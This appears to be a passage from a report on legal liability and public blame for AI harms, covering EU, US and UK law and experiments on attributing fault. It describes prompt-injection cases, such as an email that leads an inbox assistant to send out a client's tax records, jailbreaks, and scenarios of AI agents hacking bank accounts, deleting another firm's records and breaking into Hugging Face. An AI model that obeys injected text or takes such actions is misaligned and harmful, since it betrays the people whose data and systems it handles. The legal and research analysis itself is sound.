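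More specifically, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to make them resilient against outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. An assistant that sorts accountants' mail is probably not high-risk, but a system that scores job applications normally is, so the recruiter whose model obeys a hidden line in a CV could benefit from this duty.

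The robustness duty for high-risk AI systems does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under the product liability rules, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Until the robustness duty applies, a victim seeking compensation probably cannot use it to obtain that presumption.

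The AI Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the supplier's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Hennis (2026) explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*. But meeting these duties would not by itself protect a deployer from claims under other laws.

### American statutes and regulators

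Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which Governor Jared Polis signed in May (CBS News, 2026), sets a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers. It applies to important decisions, made from 1 January 2027, that an automated system has materially influenced. If someone sues over unlawful discrimination in such a decision, the court must divide fault among the deployers and developers according to how much each was at fault.

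A developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to in a contract. A contract between the two companies generally can't require one to cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts. The law creates no new joint and several liability, but it leaves existing rules on it in place.

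None of this would help the tax client, who has not suffered discrimination. Even in a discrimination case, Colorado's allocation rule mentions only developers and deployers. If an outsider planted text that made a recruitment system reject applicants of one religion, the rule would not specify whether the outsider should bear a share of the fault or how large that share should be.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* instead removes a defence, so a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This fits the usual legal position, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, that an AI system isn't a legal person and so can't be sued or compensate anyone.

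The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence of other people's fault. In the inbox case, California's law would stop the firm from blaming the assistant, but the firm could still blame the outsider, which it would want to do anyway. The client would still need an apportionment rule that kept them from bearing the outsider's share.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has also rejected the idea that AI agents act independently. Hennis reports that Ferguson told a conference in September 2026 that agents are tools. He said that when companies had described systems as escaping human control, later reviews of the records showed that the systems had followed someone's instructions. He also suggested that the FTC's powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend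 to AI developers. His conference remarks are not legally binding.

Hennis concludes that liability follows both the instruction and control, but prompt injection separates the two. The outsider gave the instruction to send the tax records, while the firm controlled the assistant's access to them. If liability followed only the instruction, it would fall on a thief nobody can find, whereas following control would place it on the firm and perhaps the developer. Ferguson's comparison with tools works well when the same person gives the instruction and controls the tool, but it doesn't settle how a court should assign liability when a stranger takes over someone else's tool.

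Ferguson has previously been reluctant to hold a developer responsible for other people's misuse. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan recalls the FTC's 2024 case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from the settlement, warning that penalising a developer because others might use a general-purpose tool to deceive people would stretch the agency's authority and discourage innovation. He can consistently deny that an agent has a will of its own and still think that its developer isn't responsible for every use. But a developer could cite the dissent in a jailbreak case, where a user has deliberately misused its model.

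### Rulings and pending cases

Courts have rejected some companies' attempts to avoid liability for what their AI systems tell users. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a dispute in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI-generated search summaries. It rejected the argument that users could check the information themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly.

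Neither case involved an attacker, and no widely known court decision addresses harm from an injected input. Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, as it would a human representative. Under that approach, the firm would have difficulty disowning the assistant's reply to the outsider. But it would matter who was suing. If a passenger had used a hidden instruction to make Air Canada's chatbot promise a free flight, the airline could object that the passenger had caused the false promise. It could not make that objection to an innocent third party whose personal details had been exposed by a similar trick.

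In a pending suit filed in November after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) had already reported a suit over attacks by OpenAI's agents in September.

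In the Hugging Face case, no outsider wrote a hostile input. OpenAI trained the models, deployed the agents and gave them their task, so it was the developer, deployer and user. A judgment could clarify which precautions a developer must take and what kinds of harm it should foresee, but it would not need to settle who pays a missing attacker's share. If section 1714.46 applies to the state's claim, OpenAI can't argue in its defense that its agents acted autonomously. The section may not apply, because it concerns harm to the plaintiff and the state's complaint is about danger to the public.

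### Does writing a hostile input count as hacking?

Even if the police found the outsider, prosecutors would have to decide which crime to charge, a problem Ryan Calo and colleagues consider in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018). The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, dates from 1986 and is largely concerned with people who get into computers without permission. The paper discusses attacks that instead make a machine-learning system misread its input. For example, an attacker could alter a stop sign so that a driverless car reads it as a speed limit, without breaking into the car's computer in the usual sense.

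The outsider in the inbox case is closer to a conventional hacker, because the aim was to obtain confidential files. But the outsider never logged in to the firm's system. They emailed a public address, and an assistant with permission to open the files sent them out. A prosecutor could argue that the outsider used the assistant to gain access without authorisation. The defence could reply that the outsider used an email to get an authorised system to release information, which may be fraud but is not unauthorised access. Zweifel-Keegan similarly warns that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far as consumer protection law.

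British law seems to fit the outsider better. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they make a computer perform any function to gain access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The outsider's email made the firm's computer open a file, and the outsider knew they had no right to see it. The employee in variant B may also be guilty if they knew they were not allowed to see the client's records.

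*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes new offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Such an offence would cover the employee's jailbreak without any argument about what counts as access. It could also catch people who test safeguards to improve them, so it would need an exception for legitimate research or a requirement that the person intended harm.

Calo and colleagues warn that if "hacking" excludes deliberately fooling a model, some harmful attacks may go unpunished, and companies may have less legal reason to defend against them. They also warn that a definition covering every input that makes a model err may discourage the researchers who find weaknesses before criminals do. The researcher in variant D already faces some risk in Britain, where supplying material can be a crime if the supplier believes that someone is likely to use it for computer misuse. A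 researcher who publishes an exact working attack may struggle to deny that belief, even if they published it to warn people.

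## How people assign blame along an AI chain

Jurors dividing the fault for a leak will rely partly on ordinary ideas about who caused what, and the client will have formed similar ideas long before any trial. Psychologists have begun to study how people apply these ideas when a person's actions lead to harm through an AI system.

### An AI robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. In all five, an AI assistant with millions of users hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the losses. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.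 Each party had its own scale, so participants could give everyone 100.

The 50 participants in Study 1 considered a scenario in which Henry asks an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides by itself to rob a bank. On average, they rated the AI higher than Henry for both causality (80.4 versus 42.2) and blame (78.4 versus 45). They most often mentioned intention or foresight when explaining their answers.

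The other four studies had about 160 participants each. Study 2 varied how much the AI decided. When Henry told it to get the money by breaking into the bank, the order reversed, and participants rated Henry's causality higher than the AI's (82 versus 62.2). In Cheung and colleagues' all-human chain, the man who carried out the attack had scored slightly higher. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to disobey than a person.

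In another version of Study 2, Henry only mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and robs the bank. Although Henry asked for nothing, participants rated his blame at 49.4, almost exactly the same as when he had asked for money. This may be because he was the only human they could rate. The result also fits the worry that the nearest person becomes a moral crumple zone.

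Study 3 swapped the roles. When the AI told Henry to rob the bank and he did, participants rated him 84.4 for causality and the AI 56.3. Henry was therefore rated higher than the AI both when he ordered the robbery and when he carried it out on the AI's orders. When the party that carried out the robbery had also thought of it, that party scored higher than the other, but Henry scored 92.7 in this case and the AI 79.5.

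### Adding the developer

Study 4 added the AI's developer to the scenario. In the version where Henry orders the robbery, the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses robbery, the developer had done too little security testing, and experts said adequate testing could have revealed the problem. Henry also went shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it.

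| Story | Henry: cause / blame | AI: cause / blame | Developer: cause / blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, Henry orders the robbery | 82.0 / 86.7 | 62.2 / 47.4 | not in the story |
| Study 2, the AI chooses robbery | 50.9 / 49.7 | 79.5 / 73.7 | not in the story |
| Study 4, Henry orders the robbery | 85.7 / 87.5 | 54.3 / 49.2 | 77.9 / 77.8 |
| Study 4, the AI chooses robbery | 38.1 / 36.4 | 73.3 / 68.5 | 81.8 / 82.2 |

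The developer was far from the robbery and did not want it, but its scores were high in both versions. When Henry ordered the robbery, he got more blame than the developer, but their causality ratings were not statistically different. Participants thought the developer (80.8) could have foreseen the losses better than Henry (71.3). As in Cheung and colleagues' study, the blame ratings total far more than 100 (214.5 in that version).

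Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence lowered people's ratings of the user but not of the AI. Their evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. When Henry, the user, ordered the robbery, his ratings for causality and blame did not fall. When he had only asked for money, both fell by about 13 points, a barely significant drop. The AI's ratings also fell, by five or six points, and the difference between the two drops was not significant.

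Study 2 also told participants that Henry wanted the money for his political campaign, a detail that Studies 1 and 4 left out. In Study 1, which had no developer in the story, Henry scored 42.2 for causality, only about four points more than in Study 4. The safest reading is that a careless developer doesn't reduce people's blame of a guilty user, but may slightly reduce their blame of an innocent one.

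### Describing the machine in more detail

Study 5 left out the developer and split the AI into a language model, which interpreted Henry's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When the AI chose robbery, participants rated causality at 78.4 for the tool, 68.7 for the language model and 25 for Henry. The component closer to the harm scored higher, as in the all-human chain.

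Henry's score is the surprising one, because he made the same request as in Studies 1 and 2, where he scored 42.2 and 50.9. The only difference was that participants read a more detailed description of the machine. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the components, which leaves less for the user. But a more detailed description can't change how responsible anyone is, any more than counting the steps in a causal chain can. If the effect is real, a lawyer could make a client look less responsible by showing the jury a more detailed diagram. The effect did not appear when Henry ordered the robbery.

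### Jurors who blame the machine

These participants could blame the AI without blaming anyone else less. Jurors who divide fault in percentages can't do that, and the law doesn't let them assign a share to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the AI's share when jurors learn about this rule.

In one study, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors, and each received two of four stories. The victim loses $100,000 in every story. In the first, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers. In the second, a restaurant owner asks an AI to speed up his website, and it deletes a neighbouring shop's records from the server they share. In the third, a man with kidney disease follows an AI's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. In the fourth, a scammer uses a fake recording to convince a man that his wife has been kidnapped.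 The company being sued had both developed and deployed the AI.

The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Jurors did so more often in the stories where the AI had clearly contributed to the harm. All the jurors then learned that the law doesn't allow assigning fault to an AI, and divided the fault again among the other three.

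Three jurors first gave the same answer about the novel (10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI), but their second answers were different.

| | Author | Company | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the company. The third increased the shares of both the author and the editor and reduced the company's. The second gave 7 of the AI's 15 points to the company and 8 to the author and the editor. Whether this shifted fault onto those two depends on the standard used. If the company should answer for its AI, it should have received all 15 points and ended up with 55%, so the juror shifted 8 points away from it. But if removing the AI should leave everyone else's shares in the same proportions, the juror shifted no fault,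 because dividing each share by 0.85 gives almost exactly the juror's answer.

This is why the estimates are so far apart. Jurors shifted fault onto the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%) by the first standard, and in 26 of 95 (27%) by the second. The second count leaves out two verdicts that had put all the fault on the AI, because there were no other shares to scale up. Both figures are percentages of verdicts, not of the AI's share of fault.

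The higher figure assumes that the company should bear all of the AI's fault. That is reasonable, and Nguyen and colleagues compare it to the rule that employers answer for their employees. But someone who rejects it could say that many of the 71 jurors did nothing wrong. The lower figure doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is better evidence that removing the AI changes how jurors compare the people involved. Some jurors may still have just changed their minds on a second reading. The experiment can't show how many, because no group divided the fault again without being told the rule.

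In the last phase, jurors learned how their percentages would affect compensation, and a calculator showed what each party might have to pay. Some learned a rule with a threshold, such as one under which a victim with half the fault gets nothing. Few jurors adjusted their findings to get around such a rule, although there was concern that sympathetic jurors would. They moved a party across the threshold in 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among jurors who had learned only rules without one. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, though all four together slightly increased the number of verdicts that favoured the victim.

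Jurors who did cross a threshold tended to give new reasons about the facts instead of mentioning the rule. One raised the company's share for the leaked novel from 10% to 51%, exactly the level at which it could owe the full compensation. The juror assumed the company had given the editor reason to think the novel would be safe, which the story didn't say.

Nguyen and colleagues infer that careless deployers and users of AI could be made jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to help victims. Joint and several liability would protect a victim when jurors had shifted the AI's share of the blame to a user with no money, but not when they had shifted it to the victim. The accountancy client may be less likely to be blamed in this way than the victims in the experiment, most of whom had been careless, such as by ignoring advice to back up their data.

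### Hiring and hospital decisions

In an earlier study, participants who blamed the AI did not blame its developer any less. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 people about an AI system that rejects a job applicant or wrongly classifies a hospital patient as non-critical. Participants separately rated how much blame the AI, its developer and its deployer (which the study calls the user) deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who justified blaming the AI gave it about 1.8 points more than others did, and gave the developer about 0.3 points more.

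This is compatible with the results from the mock jurors. When people rate each party on a separate scale, they can blame the AI without blaming anyone else less. If the shares have to total 100%, any fault that jurors assign to the AI reduces what is left for the other parties, and removing the AI means its share has to be redistributed among them. A court that wants to know how jurors see each party might therefore learn more by asking about each one separately before asking for percentages.

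Participants also blamed the developer and the deployer for different things. When the AI's stated reason for its decision was that the person was a woman, blame rose most for the developer. When the patient died instead of recovering with medication, blame rose most for the hospital, which had deployed the AI. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, since developers influence how a system reaches its decisions and hospitals decide where to use it. Blame for the AI depended mostly on whether participants thought a machine could be blamed at all.

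If people judge the accountancy firm in the same way, they will blame it more when the thief uses the tax records to take out loans than when the thief never opens them, even though the firm took the same precautions in both cases.

### No study includes the outsider

None of these experiments has a character who writes a hostile input for someone else's AI system. Henry comes closest to being an attacker when he orders the robbery, which makes the story resemble variant B, where the employee steals the records. But his order is misuse rather than a jailbreak, because the AI commits the crime he asks for without his having to get past a refusal.

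Like the inbox case, the kidnapping story includes a deliberate wrongdoer whom the police never find. But this scammer acts after the AI has produced its output, and the jurors' form didn't list him. The jurors had to divide all the fault among the family he robbed, the fan who made the recordings, the company and its AI, so their verdicts can't show how much people would blame those four if they could also blame the criminal.

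People will probably give the outsider in variant A a very high rating and the assistant a much lower one, because the outsider chose both the goal and the means, as Henry did when he ordered the robbery. The developer should also score high if people know that it saw similar attacks succeed in its own tests. Participants gave the developer 77.9 for causality even though Henry had freely and knowingly ordered the robbery, a choice that would have reduced the rating to almost nothing if they had followed Hart and Honoré's doctrine.

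It is less clear whether an attacker's guilt lowers the developer's rating. The developer's rating was about the same whether Henry was guilty or innocent, but the developer's own conduct also changed between the two versions. It released a system it knew to be dangerous when Henry was guilty, and neglected its tests when he was innocent. If people think knowingly releasing a dangerous system is worse, Henry's guilt might have lowered the developer's rating enough to hide that difference.

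The results are weak evidence of how people would judge the employee who asks for help with the inbox. The robbery served a goal that Henry gave the AI when he asked for money, whereas the theft of the tax records served only the outsider's goal. Participants could also blame the outsider, which might greatly lower their ratings of the employee. Or they might still blame the employee for being involved, as they blamed Henry for mentioning his campaign.

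Carro and Lagnado's study has no separate deployer, and the hospital in Lima and colleagues' study makes no decision about access or safeguards. The studies reviewed here therefore provide no evidence about how people would judge the firm for connecting the assistant to its client files. None of them tests poisoned training data or a researcher who publishes an attack. A study could directly test how the outsider affects blame by using the inbox story with and without the outsider while keeping everyone else's conduct the same.

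### Competence or bias

Even if such a test found that most people blame the employee, it might not show that the employee is to blame. We would also need to know why they gave that answer.

One result from Study 4 suggests that people's ratings of causality don't measure causation alone. When Henry ordered the robbery, participants thought removing the AI would have done much more to prevent the losses than removing Henry. They put the likelihood of the losses at 23.8 out of 100 without the AI and 58.8 without Henry. Yet they gave Henry 85.7 for causality and the AI 54.3. Something besides the difference he made to the outcome, perhaps his intention, must have raised his rating.

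In a similar effect, people see someone who breaks a rule as more of a cause of the harm, and researchers have long debated why. Güver and Kneer (2025) set out four explanations in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*. The first is that a broken rule leads people to imagine someone keeping it and to notice that the harm would then not have happened. The second is that people sometimes take a question about causes to be about who is accountable. The third, the responsibility view, is that the ordinary idea of a cause already includes responsibility, so people who rate the rule-breaker as more of a cause are using the idea correctly. The fourth, the bias view, is that people want to blame the rule-breaker and exaggerate that person's causal role to justify it.

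Alicke's finding about the speeding driver hiding cocaine seemed to support the bias view. But Sytsma, who defends the responsibility view, found that people also thought this man was a worse driver than the one hiding a present, and driving ability is relevant to responsibility for a crash.

Güver and Kneer avoided this problem by using rules unrelated to the harm. Their five experiments had 2,688 participants. In one story, the person running special effects at a music festival sprays coloured powder over the crowd, not knowing that it can burn. Mark's cigarette sets it alight, and several people are injured. In some versions, Mark had ignored a smoking ban. In others, he had broken a rule against going topless or had refused to wear a green cap for a world-record attempt. In all these versions, participants rated Mark as more of a cause and more blameworthy than when he had broken no rule.

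Other participants read two versions side by side, one with a broken rule and one without. For them, the clothing rules made almost no difference. More than 70% gave the same causal rating to a man who had gone topless as to one who had broken no rule, and more than 80% did so for the man without the cap. Only about a third did so when he had ignored the smoking ban. A second story gave similar results, except that a sensible but unrelated rule still had a small effect. So people seem to regard the effect of irrelevant rules as a mistake, but most stand by the effect of relevant ones. Güver and Kneer accept that this is a problem for the bias view, but point out that some biases persist even after people notice them.

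This comparison suggests how to decide which judgments about AI deserve weight. A developer's failure to test its model is like ignoring the smoking ban, because testing is meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. People would probably still count it against the developer after reflection. Describing the machine as two components seems more like the green cap. If participants read both descriptions together, they would probably give Henry the same rating each time, although nobody has tried this. The extra blame for the hospital whose patient died may also be a mistake, since Güver and Kneer cite earlier studies in which a bad outcome had little effect on blame when people compared the cases directly.

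Knowing that an accident happened can also distort judgments of whether it was foreseeable. Güver and Kneer asked some participants whether an accident was foreseeable before revealing that it had happened, and asked others afterwards. Those who already knew judged it more foreseeable, and only they thought that breaking an irrelevant rule had made it more so. Carro and Lagnado's participants all knew about the robbery when they rated the developer's foresight at 80.8, so that figure is probably too high. In a real case, test results from before the model's release are better evidence of what the developer could have foreseen than a jury's impression after a leak.

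Even a judgment that survives reflection could be wrong, because most people can share a mistake. In Lima and colleagues' experiments, 417 participants gave reasons for blaming the machine and 174 rejected the idea. Those counts don't settle whether a machine can deserve blame. That depends on arguments such as Porter and colleagues' claim that an AI system can't choose to act differently. But philosophers can't ignore ordinary judgments entirely, because their own arguments start from judgments about cases. The case against the pie fallacy, for example, rests partly on the intuition that an assassin is no less responsible because someone else fired too. A developer that says it is obviously too remote to blame is also relying on an intuition, one that Carro and Lagnado's participants did not share.

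Ordinary judgments have more authority in law. Güver and Kneer quote Lord Wright, an English judge, who said in 1942 that causation should be understood as "the man in the street" would understand it. If jurors treat the accountancy firm as more of a cause because it had broken an unrelated rule, their bias affects the verdict. A judge might reduce this risk by asking them whether a firm that had taken the same precautions but kept the rule would have been any less at fault for the leak.
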